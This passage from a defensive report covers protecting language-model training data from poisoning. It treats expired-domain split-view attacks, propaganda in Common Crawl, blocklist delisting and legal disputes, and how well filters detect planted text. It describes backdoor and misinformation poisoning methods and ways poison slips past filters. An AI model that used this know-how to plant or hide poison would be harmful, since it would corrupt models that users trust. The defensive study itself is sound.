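An entry limited to a range of dates also doesn't go stale, because the saved pages it covers never change. Li, Dunn and colleagues treated lists of malicious files differently from lists of addresses for the same reason, since a file's contents never change and a malicious file therefore cannot become harmless. An entry for valleyherald.example from September 2021 to a date in 2026 may be mistaken, but if it is correct now, it will still be correct in 20 years.

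The pipeline has to apply dated entries before it removes repeated URLs. The propagandist may put new text at the newspaper's old addresses to benefit from the links that already point there. If the pipeline keeps only the latest copy of each URL, it discards the newspaper's article and keeps the propaganda. A dated filter that runs afterwards removes the propaganda too, so the dataset contains neither version.

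### What expired domains cost

Carlini and colleagues showed how cheaply an attacker could poison image datasets by buying expired domains. The developers of these datasets often publish only a list of image addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what users download from it. The researchers called this split-view poisoning, because the user sees something different from what the dataset's maker saw.

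They looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, counted it as expired if it had no directory entry either time, and checked whether it was for sale. The table gives some of the results.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
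| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even a new one could be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before its release. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. In a simulated attack, the researchers replaced only 1,000 images and trained a model on the altered dataset. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker wanted.

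To see whether anybody still downloaded the images, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They answered requests with an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

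After the researchers warned the datasets' makers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if even one bit of an image changes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check the hashes. Three datasets released in 2023 still had no hashes. The check is effective, but it also rejects many images that are probably harmless. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. The rest had changed, in many cases probably because a website had resized or recompressed them.

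Common Crawl is less exposed to this attack because it distributes saved copies of pages. Somebody who buys valleyherald.example today cannot alter the newspaper's articles in a snapshot from 2015. But the buyer inherits the domain's incoming links and reputation, which may help new pages get into later snapshots and past an allowlist. Hashes don't help against this, because legitimate websites also publish new pages. A developer could instead treat a domain as a new site whenever it changes owners.

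### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, shows how fast a source can grow in Common Crawl. The network has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of Russian propaganda, and *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit from April 2026, calls it almost certain that the aim is to influence language models. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council research group behind the audit, searched Common Crawl for the network's English site. It found 37 articles in the whole archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

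The site provides a sitemap, a directory that makes its pages easy for crawlers to collect. It had been adding articles since 2023, but Common Crawl only began saving them much faster in November 2024. A blocklist that omitted the site in early 2024 would have let in a few dozen of its pages at most, but the same list applied to the following year's snapshots would have let in tens of thousands.

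It is unknown whether any model has learned from these pages. DFRLab acknowledges that a page in Common Crawl may not end up in a model's training data, because developers filter what they take. Its researchers tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, by giving it the opening of an article to see whether it would produce the rest. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the researchers could not use it to test for those articles.

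They tried older propaganda instead. When given the start of a 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model could not reproduce anything from RRN, another Russian operation's site, even though Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages.

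DFRLab takes the RRN result as a sign that archived pages do not always reach a model. That may be right, but the test is better at confirming that a model trained on a text than at ruling it out. Models mostly memorize passages they have seen many times, and a model could absorb the claims in 10,000 different articles without being able to recite any of them. DFRLab's statement that "LLM training data has already been compromised" is therefore well supported for the RT article, but not yet for the Pravda network.

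Nicolo Brandizzi, who has worked on training data for a multilingual model, describes running a much larger search in *The Digital Poisoners*. The search checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 against a list of 306 domains associated with the network. Matches rose from 3,783 in 2013 to 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. Brandizzi could not analyze the English pages. Of the documents counted, 34% were in Ukrainian and 34% in Slovak.

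These numbers are hard to reconcile with DFRLab's account, in which the English site only started to grow in 2023. According to a footnote in Brandizzi's post, only about 2.68% of the documents were "hardcore propaganda" and some of the sites carry legitimate news, which probably explains much of the difference. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages and appears in the names of respectable newspapers, including Ukrainska Pravda in Ukraine and Pravda in Slovakia. If the list of 306 domains included such papers, that would explain both the early dates and the two main languages.

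The same doubt applies to Brandizzi's search of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. The part that Nvidia rated as high quality contained 30 matching documents per million (21,998 in all), compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that quality filters do not reliably detect subtle propaganda. The filters may also have correctly rated professionally edited news more highly.

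A developer who excluded all 306 domains listed for the Pravda network might lose a large part of the Ukrainian and Slovak journalism in the corpus. Giving each domain a start date of 2023 or later would keep the older articles, but a newspaper that was never part of the network should not be on the list at all. Checking the domains with the most matches by hand, as Penedo and colleagues did for RefinedWeb, would probably reveal such a large mistake quickly.

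## Delisting: appeals, errors and who answers for a list

A newspaper blocklisted by mistake stays on the list until somebody notices and gets the entry removed. Some mail blocklists drop entries automatically after a period without abuse. Others let owners remove their own entries, ask for evidence that the problem is fixed, or charge for faster removal. Removal from a mail blocklist takes effect almost at once, because mail servers check the current list for every message. A developer can correct an exclusion list just as quickly, but the correction doesn't change a model already trained on the filtered text.

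### Norms for mail blocklists

*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471; Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) gives guidelines for DNSBL operators. It came from a research group on spam and is not a binding standard. Under the guidelines, operators may list whomever they like, provided that they publish their criteria and follow them. Some operators had listed people for insulting them, and Lewis and Sergeant see nothing inherently wrong with such "spite listings" if the operator discloses the practice.

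Entries should normally expire after a period that suits the kind of abuse. A list that detects abuse automatically can drop entries after a short time, because a sender who starts again will soon be relisted. The domains of proven bad actors can stay on a list much longer, or until the owner asks for removal and the operator checks that the domain qualifies.

Owners should have a private way to ask for removal, and an operator must not use its own list to block their requests. The operator should answer within two days and must answer within seven. For many lists, Lewis and Sergeant favor removal with "no questions asked". The system removes an entry as soon as the owner asks and restores it if the abuse continues. The operator can limit repeated requests to stop spammers from exploiting this. Under this policy, wrong entries do little damage and small disputes are less likely to escalate.

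Under the guidelines, if a faulty detector produces a batch of wrong entries, the operator should also delete any entries that might be wrong and tell users. An operator who closes a list must warn users first, preferably for a month or more, and must not list the whole internet while shutting it down. The operator should also keep the domain name registered indefinitely, which would have prevented SpamCannibal's failure.

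Spamhaus follows most of this advice. According to the *Frequently asked questions* about its domain list, entries expire automatically once a domain no longer meets the criteria. Owners who can't wait can fill in a form, and an approved removal usually takes a few minutes but can take up to 24 hours to reach every user. When criminals hack a legitimate website, Spamhaus lists only the affected host, so an entry for blog.example.org would not cover the rest of example.org.

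However, Spamhaus keeps most of its specific criteria secret. Lewis and Sergeant allow operators to withhold their exact algorithms and data but want the criteria to be clear, so it is debatable whether Spamhaus complies. Spamhaus departs more clearly from their advice in its separate list of internet addresses. Lewis and Sergeant discourage most lists from restricting who may request removal, but Spamhaus tells owners in its *Frequently asked questions* to fix the problem and then persuade their internet provider to make the request. This rule gives Spamhaus a second opinion from somebody who can inspect the server, but it leaves the owner dependent on the provider's goodwill.

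Removal from any Spamhaus list is free, but UCEPROTECT, another blocklist operator, charges for early removal. According to Palisade's *Email blocklist · UCEPROTECT-Network*, an entry for a single address expires free of charge seven days after the last detected abuse, and only payment gets it removed sooner. In a complaint posted to a network-abuse mailing list, Worbs (2021) put the fees at 89, 249 and 449 Swiss francs for UCEPROTECT's three levels and argued that an operator who charges for delisting cannot be neutral.

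UCEPROTECT's defenders reply that nobody has to pay, since the entry expires anyway. Lewis and Sergeant's rule covers that case too, because it forbids fees for "faster handling" as well as for removal. They warn that such fees come close to extortion and advise mail administrators to avoid lists that charge fees. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) opens with this advice. The hosting company Worldstream tells customers in *Why we ignore UCEPROTECT listings* (2024) that few mail systems rely on the list. Worldstream has an interest in playing down listings of its own addresses, but if it is right, UCEPROTECT has lost much of its influence because of the fees.

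Lewis and Sergeant hold mail administrators responsible for what they block, even when they rely on someone else's list. The list's operator publishes an opinion, which doesn't affect anyone's mail until an administrator acts on it. But the best-known lawsuit over a blocklist was against its operator.

### e360 v. Spamhaus

In December 2003 Spamhaus added e360 Insight, a marketing company near Chicago, and its owner David Linhardt to a register of known spammers. The register was for senders that at least three internet providers had thrown off for breaking their terms of use. e360 said that no provider had ever thrown it off and that it had told Spamhaus about the mistake. It sued in Illinois for defamation and for interference with its contracts and business prospects.

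*E360 INSIGHT v. the Spamhaus Project* (Ripple, 2007), the first of two appeal rulings, recounts that Spamhaus, a British nonprofit, then had the case moved to a federal court. It filed an answer with 14 defenses, including that the court had no jurisdiction over it. A month later its lawyer told the judge that Spamhaus wanted to withdraw the answer and take no further part, and the judge asked whether it wanted to lose.

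In September 2006 the court entered a default judgment, which meant that e360 won without having to prove that the listing was wrong. The court awarded the full $11,715,000 that Linhardt had claimed in a sworn statement. *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, the trial court's later opinion on damages, shows that $9,250,000 of this was for work that e360 might have won from prospective customers and $2,465,000 was for actual and pending contracts. The court also prohibited Spamhaus from listing e360 again without clear and convincing evidence that e360 had broken US law.

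Spamhaus then hired new lawyers and appealed. The appeals court upheld the default judgment because Spamhaus had chosen not to defend the case, but threw out both the damages and the ban on relisting. Judge Ripple explained that the default established only that the original listing was false and did not give e360 "a free pass for all time". The ban also replaced Spamhaus's criterion for listing, a breach of providers' terms, with a breach of US law. The court noted that an order forbidding future statements raises sensitive questions of free speech.

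Back in the trial court, e360 only had to give a reasonable estimate of its losses. Linhardt repeatedly failed to appear for questioning, and the company's figure rose to $135 million before falling to $122 million at trial and $30 million in closing arguments. The judge believed almost none of it and awarded $27,000 for one month's payments from three lost customers, plus a dollar for each of the other two claims. Hamilton (2011), in *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, found the $27,000 too high because it was revenue and e360 had not shown how much of it would have been profit. The appeals court reduced the total to three dollars, and Spamhaus (2011) announced the ruling as a victory.

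The case is weak evidence that operators are safe from lawsuits. No court examined whether e360 was a spammer, and the final award was low largely because e360 handled its case badly. A better-organized plaintiff with proper accounts might have won much more. Spamhaus was also in litigation for five years over one entry, which would be a heavy burden for a volunteer who maintains a list in their spare time.

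Hamilton noted that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email", since internet providers did that. An AI developer who compiles an exclusion list and applies it to their own data does the blocking themselves. But a website owner would struggle to show lost profits, because most websites earn nothing from a model that trains on their pages. The legal risk probably comes mainly from publishing the list, especially if it labels named outlets as propaganda.

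### How Wikipedia demotes a source

Deciding whether a news outlet is reliable takes judgment, unlike checking whether a server sends spam, which is mostly a matter of fact. English Wikipedia's editors make such judgments in public. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on a noticeboard, and a serious dispute may lead to a formal request for comment, which usually stays open for about a month. An editor who took no part in the discussion then decides what the participants agreed, based on the strength of their arguments and Wikipedia's policies as well as how many editors took each side.

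Wikipedia's strongest editorial verdict on a source is deprecation, which means that editors should generally not cite it, though they may still cite it for what it says about itself. Wikipedia's software can warn anyone who tries to add a link to a deprecated source. A separate blacklist, used mainly against spam, stops people from saving links to the sites on it.

In 2017 editors deprecated a source for the first time, the British tabloid the Daily Mail. They reconsidered and upheld the decision the following year. Editors can reopen any verdict, though others will expect new evidence or arguments. They can also limit a verdict to certain dates. For example, they rate articles on the technology site CNET as generally reliable if they were published before a new owner bought it in October 2020, but as unreliable from November 2022, when the site began publishing articles written with AI.

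An outlet has no vote as such and can't force a review, but it can find out that the encyclopedia's editors demoted it, read every argument and see who made the decision. A developer who uses the editors' decisions also gets this record. However, the editors judge whether a source is good enough to cite, which is a stricter test than whether its text would harm a model. For example, a model could learn a lot about football from tabloid reports that would be poor material for an encyclopedia.

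### Disputes over reliability ratings

Organizations that sell or publish ratings have faced much fiercer attacks than Wikipedia's editors. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit founded in Britain, rates news sites so advertisers can avoid those with a high risk of disinformation. In December 2022 it named the ten American sites it considered riskiest. Most were conservative or libertarian, including the New York Post and Reason magazine, and critics accused GDI of punishing political opinions. GDI says its method is neutral and rates signs of risk, not political positions.

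GDI's definition of disinformation makes the argument harder to settle because it includes "adversarial narratives", which can mislead or stir up hostility without containing a false statement. In 2024 the British magazine UnHerd reported that GDI had reviewed the magazine's rating and refused to change it because of what GDI considered anti-LGBTQI+ narratives. An outlet can appeal after correcting a false story, but if the objection is to its opinions, the appeal can succeed only if the outlet or the rater changes its mind.

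International Business Times UK's *Not What We Need Right Now* (2026) reports on emails in which officials at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, questioned a GDI proposal to "defund, downrank and deplatform" news outlets in three countries. The proposal stalled. It supports the critics' view that GDI wanted its ratings to have consequences well beyond advertising, but US officials did not simply go along with it.

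The US government has since turned against such groups. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa restrictions on a former European commissioner and several campaigners against hate and disinformation, including GDI's head, Clare Melford. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called them agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". Kaye (2026), a former United Nations expert on freedom of expression, rejects the charge in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters*, saying there is no censorship. In July 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the department's wider visa policy. According to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*, the judge found that a coalition of researchers was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints. *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026) reports that the policy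 also covered fact-checkers and content moderators.

NewsGuard, an American company whose journalists rate news sites, has been fighting the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In late 2024 Andrew Ferguson, soon to be the FTC's chair, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts to censor conservative and independent media. He also said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". NewsGuard replies that it applies transparent, apolitical criteria, and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized or sued it over low ratings.

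U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes what happened next. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records covering nearly everything NewsGuard had done since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before petitioning the agency to cancel the demand. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued, accusing the FTC of retaliating against its journalism. FIRE (2026), the free-speech group that represents NewsGuard, argues that the First Amendment protects the ratings. The FTC denied any retaliation when it rejected the petition.

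The FTC dropped the demand in April 2026 only because it had reached a settlement with three large advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. These companies may no longer direct an advertiser's money according to views about the accuracy of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. An earlier merger agreement had imposed similar terms on a fourth company, Omnicom. NewsGuard says the agreements stop it from selling its ratings to advertising agencies.

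A federal judge refused to suspend the restrictions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the appeals judges also pressed its lawyer about harm at a hearing in October. They do not appear to have ruled by early December. But in a similar case, Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, won an injunction against an FTC investigation in August 2025, and an appeals court kept the injunction in place that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025).

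None of these rulings decides whether the ratings are biased. Lower average scores for conservative sites would not prove bias, because those sites might publish more false stories. Apolitical criteria don't rule out bias either, since the people applying them could still be biased. A developer could test for bias by having raters with different politics score the same articles without the outlets' names, then comparing the scores.

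The agreements with advertising companies don't cover training data, but they could still affect developers who use the ratings. If raters lose their main customers, they may stop updating their ratings, and the developers' lists will grow outdated. Developers may also have to defend the ratings against the same charge of bias.

### Appeals after a model has trained

When a mail server blocks a message, the sender usually gets a rejection notice, often with the name of the blocklist. A website owner gets no notice when an AI developer excludes their site from training data. The crawler visits as usual and the page goes into Common Crawl, but the developer's program discards it months later. The owner can search for their domain in an open dataset, but not in one that a company keeps private.

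Even an owner who discovers the exclusion may not know whom to ask. Suppose UT1 wrongly lists a sexual health clinic as an adult site. The clinic can write to the university in Toulouse, which may remove the entry. But the RefinedWeb developers made a copy of the list, and the Olmo 3 developers reused that copy. If the university corrects its list, the error remains in both copies until somebody updates them.

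Many site owners would not appeal, because they gain little from being in a training set and some would rather stay out. Those with the strongest reason to appeal include marketers and propagandists who want a model to repeat their claims. The security vendor that Liu and colleagues studied accepted 98% of complaints about wrong blocks, but those complaints came from customers who wanted to visit the blocked sites. A developer shouldn't expect appeals from site owners to be nearly as trustworthy, or use the number of appeals to estimate how many entries are wrong.

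A successful appeal also takes a long time to have any effect. Suppose a developer finalizes the training data every March and releases a new model every September. If the clinic wins its appeal in April, its pages will be too late for that year's model and will first be used in the one released 17 months after the appeal. The loss is reversible, because the clinic's old pages are still in the archive and the developer can train the next model on them.

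The delay makes it risky to remove entries with no questions asked. That policy suits email because the operator can relist a spammer within hours. But if a poisoner gets a site delisted the day before the developer finalizes the data, relisting it the next day is too late to keep its documents out of the model. Developers should review appeals before removing entries, and stop removing entries early enough before each training run to check past removals. They should examine archived pages as well as the live site, since an owner can clean up the site or show reviewers a harmless version.

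If a new owner appeals, the reviewer should give the entry an end date instead of deleting it. If the site should never have been listed, the developer should delete the entry and check whether the same evidence led to other wrong entries.

### Whether to publish the list

Publishing an exclusion list would let site owners find mistakes without waiting for the developer to notify them. Outside researchers could check whether the list favors one political side or removes too much text in a small language. Other developers could reuse the list and report errors. If the list isn't published, the public has to trust a company's judgment about which newspapers a model may learn from.

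Keeping a list secret is more useful in pretraining than in email, where a spammer can look up their own address or see whether messages arrive. A poisoner whose site is on a private list may keep filling it with documents that the developer will never train on. Suppose they own 20 sites with 50 poisoned documents on each, and the developer has listed 18. Only 100 documents get through, too few for the backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. If the developer publishes the list, the poisoner can put all 1,000 documents on the two unlisted sites before the next crawl, and they will all get through unless the developer finds those sites in time.

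Delaying publication of the list until the training data is final protects the current model, but attackers still learn which of their sites to abandon before the next crawl. Detailed criteria would help them even more by showing them how to keep a new site off the list. Lewis and Sergeant recommend a public record of why each entry exists, but they let operators withhold details that would help spammers, such as which addresses are traps.

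A developer could similarly publish its general criteria and the number of pages it removed in each language. Attackers would learn little from this, but the public could see a loss such as a tenth of the Uyghur text. An owner could look up their own domain after proving that they control it, for instance by placing a file on the site. A poisoner could do this for all 20 of their sites, so the developer would have to limit requests and watch for groups of related domains. Independent auditors could see the full list in confidence.

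The case for keeping entries secret is weakest for news outlets. Regulators, including Latvia's, already publish many of their bans, and an outlet with regular readers can't easily move to a new domain. A wrong or biased entry is also most likely to matter to the public when it concerns a newspaper. Developers could publish the entries for news outlets, with reasons and a way to appeal, and keep private the entries for sites that seem to exist only to plant text for crawlers.

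## Document-level detection: what reading the text can and cannot find

A poisoned comment on a reputable blog gets past any sensible exclusion list, so a developer can catch it only by examining the text. Document-level detection needs no record of a site's past abuse, and an attacker can't evade it by moving to a new domain. But most of the methods developers use are meant for other purposes, such as discarding spam or keeping a dangerous subject out of a model.

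| Method | What it measures | Designed to find poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | How closely a text resembles text the developer wants | No |
| Perplexity filter | How badly a language model predicts the text | No |
| Anomaly detector | How much a text differs from the rest of a collection | No, but it could catch unusual poison |
| Topic classifier | Whether a text is about a chosen subject | No |
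| Language-model judge | Whatever its instructions describe | Only if the instructions describe poison |
| Knowledge-base check | Whether claims agree with recorded facts | Yes, for false claims |
| Corpus-wide pattern search | Whether many examples share a suspicious pattern | Yes |

### Text that looks wrong

Developers train a quality classifier on examples of good and bad text, then use it to score other documents by how closely they resemble the good examples. The good examples often come from Wikipedia or educational sites. A poisoned document gets a low score only if it is also poorly written or differs from the good examples in some other way.

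A quality classifier caught all the poison made by Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*. They wanted the owner of a dataset to be able to prove that somebody else had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both random tokens, and leaves them out of the dataset. A program then searches for other texts that would change the model in the same direction as training on the secret would. It tries to maximize

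cos(g_secret, g_poison),

where each g is a gradient, a list showing how training on a text would adjust each of the model's parameters. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Models of up to 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret when less than 0.005% of their training tokens were poisoned.

Searching the dataset for the secret would find nothing. But the poisoned texts were strings of unrelated words and fragments, and a quality classifier from Nvidia rated every one as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make the texts look natural, and they warn that further work could make such poison stealthier. They don't report how much clean text the classifier rated as low quality, so its precision is unknown.

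A perplexity filter is another way to catch gibberish. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i ),

where p_i is the probability that a language model gave to the i-th token after processing the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Suppose a document like those Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor starts with 200 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 10, followed by 600 random tokens, each with a probability of one in 50,000. The perplexity of the whole document is about 6,000, so almost any threshold would catch it. Now suppose that an otherwise ordinary page of 1,000 tokens contains a trigger of ten random tokens. The page's perplexity is about 11 instead of 10. The developer could measure short passages separately, but this would also flag part numbers, web addresses and unfamiliar names.

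Bouaziz and colleagues report an average perplexity of 8.6 for their poison and consider this high enough to filter it out. But many ordinary web pages score about the same, and gibberish should score in the thousands. The figure may be the logarithm of the perplexity, since exp(8.6) is about 5,400. They don't give a figure for clean text, which would settle the question.

Fluent nonsense is harder to catch. In a simulation of poisoned comments, Graf and colleagues had a language model write one claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains why people there do crazy stunts. The page with this comment passed the Olmo 3 quality filter with a score almost 300 times the threshold for its topic. The filter scores the quality of whole pages and does not check whether their claims are true.

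### Examples that stand out

An anomaly detector learns what is typical of a collection and flags the examples that differ most. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three such detectors and a language-model judge on 5,040 clean examples and 100 poisoned ones. The examples were mathematics questions and answers for fine-tuning a model, a far smaller and more uniform collection than a web crawl.

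The attacker in this study wants the finished model to reveal questions that other people contributed. They submit ordinary questions with answers, along with exchanges in which a user asks for a question on some topic and gets one. With only 50 poisoned examples, a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of the deduplicated examples. Furukawa and Oprea ran the detectors on the instructions alone, the responses alone, and both together.

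| Method | Text examined | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Instruction | 0% | 0% |
| CVDD | Response | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE | Instruction | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| DATE | Response | 0% | 0% |
| DATE | Both | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | Instruction | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | Response | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK | Both | 0% | 0% |
| Language-model judge | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% |

Half of the ten configurations caught nothing. The judge did slightly worse than picking examples at random, which would give a precision of about 1.9%. Its instructions covered relevance, safety, privacy and similar criteria, and a sensible mathematics question meets all of them.

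DATE's 40% recall on instructions is probably less impressive than it looks. It flagged 2% of the collection, or about 100 examples at most, and its precision was 2%, so about two of those were poisoned. If two were 40% of the poison, only about five distinct poisoned instructions remained after removing duplicates, presumably because the attacker's requests followed a template.

CVDD did much better than chance when it examined the responses, but it would still leave about 61 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data, and 50 were enough to increase the leak. Poisoned documents would probably be even harder to detect in a web crawl, because it already contains text as varied as recipes, court judgments, song lyrics and computer code, so being unusual doesn't make a document suspicious.

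### Removing a subject

Filters have done better at keeping a subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to train models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to collect 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks. The developer can send the rest to a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labeled examples, or drop them all.

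On a test set that included web pages, the list of terms caught 98.2% of the documents on the unwanted subject, with a precision of 44.0%. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the subject from 43% to between 34% and 37%, depending on the filter. Guessing would give 25%. The average score on general benchmarks hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of further training.

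Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that their filter reduced the model's accuracy on questions about these weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would again give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. They found no significant loss in the harmless abilities they tested.

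These results are little evidence that filters can find hidden poison, because a virology paper is much easier to recognize. Its vocabulary reveals its subject, developers can collect thousands of examples to train a classifier on, and its author has no reason to disguise it. Missing a few papers also does little damage, since a model needs a lot of text to learn virology. But a filter with the same 98.2% recall would let through 360 of 20,000 planted documents, which is enough for a simple backdoor.

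O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other teams had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should work better against a planted false fact than against a planted attitude, provided the filter can find the documents.

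### Harmless text that filters remove

O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much text to removing too little. After looking at samples of what their filter had removed, they concluded that its false positive rate was probably high, though they did not measure its precision on the real training data. The samples included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, a news report on oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

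Both the list of terms and the classifier caught these documents. The classifier scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1, and the researchers had set it to reject a document if any chunk scored above about 0.01. Dropping every document with two or more listed terms removed 8.4% of the pretraining data. Sending those documents to the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 0.9%. A developer can therefore keep most of the text that the list alone would remove, but will miss more of the unwanted documents.

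Word filters made similar mistakes much earlier. Google researchers built C4, a dataset of English web pages, from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot and dropped every page that contained a word on a public list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted a sample of the excluded pages into groups by content and found that only about 31% were in groups made up mainly of sexual material. Other groups contained scientific, medical and legal pages.

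The audit also estimated the pages' dialects and found that the filter had removed 42% of the pages most likely in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English. Unintended losses like these were one reason RefinedWeb's developers filtered adult sites by URL instead.

### Language-model judges and the cost of reading

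A developer can also describe the unwanted text in words and ask a language model whether each document fits the description. This makes it easy to change the criteria, because there is no classifier to retrain. Chen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, a written description of dangerous weapons information. They compared it with several cheaper methods using the F1 score,

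F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The prompted judge scored 0.96 and a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the smaller model. They also tried a two-step filter that combined both models. Models trained on the text it filtered had slightly more knowledge of the dangerous subject than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suggest that real web pages differ from the test documents, which language models had written. A judge's score on artificial examples is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will filter a crawl.

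The cost of a judge depends mainly on its size and on how much it has to read. Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, while processing a token without training on it takes about 2 operations per parameter. If the judge has J parameters and reads k tokens for every token in the final training set, its cost as a share of the cost of training is

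2 × J × k × D / (6 × P × D) = k × J / (3 × P).

Running a 7-billion-parameter judge on only the final training text for a 70-billion-parameter model adds about 3% to the compute used for training. Running it on the raw crawl adds about 33% if the crawl is ten times larger than the final text. A developer would normally put such a judge near the end of the pipeline, after filters that use less compute have discarded most of the pages.

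O'Brien and colleagues kept the cost of their most expensive filtering setup to 0.83% of the cost of training. Their list of terms needs only ordinary text searches, and the classifier examined less than a tenth of the documents. But a document that the cheap step misses never reaches the expensive one. If the steps have recalls r₁ and r₂, and r₂ covers only the bad documents that reach the second step, the combined recall is

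r = r₁ × r₂.

The list of terms worked because the researchers knew what to look for. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger or claim can't write such a list. Sending a random tenth of the corpus to a judge instead would catch only a tenth of the poison, even if the judge were perfect.

### Checking claims against recorded facts

False claims can at least contradict something already known. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to a review article, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increased harmful completions by 4.8%. The usual medical benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because the poisoned models did as well on them as clean ones.

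Alber and colleagues then checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, for instance between a drug and a disease it treats. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies a precision of about 80%. It works on fluent text because it compares the text's claims with recorded facts, regardless of style.

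However, Alber and colleagues applied the check to a trained model's output. A developer could try it on training documents, but web pages are harder to check. They contain many claims that they don't endorse, such as a myth that the next sentence corrects, and they report new findings that the graph doesn't yet include. If the developer removed every claim without a matching link, the model would learn little that wasn't already in the graph.

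Attackers can also target the graph. Researchers often build biomedical knowledge graphs from published papers, so a developer who relies on one has to trust those papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues examined whether an attacker could corrupt such a graph with text written by a language model.

Many planted claims have no recorded answer to check them against. A knowledge graph can store the fact that the Yangtze is shorter than the Nile, but not whether Boeing makes better aircraft than Airbus.

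### Rewriting every document

Some developers improve the quality of their training data by having a language model rewrite web pages in clearer prose. This could also destroy poison without anyone having to find it. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used in their pretraining experiments. They inserted each kind into more than 250 pages that had passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote each page in paragraphs of up to 225 words, under instructions to paraphrase the text in the style of Wikipedia.

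| Poison | What had to survive | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
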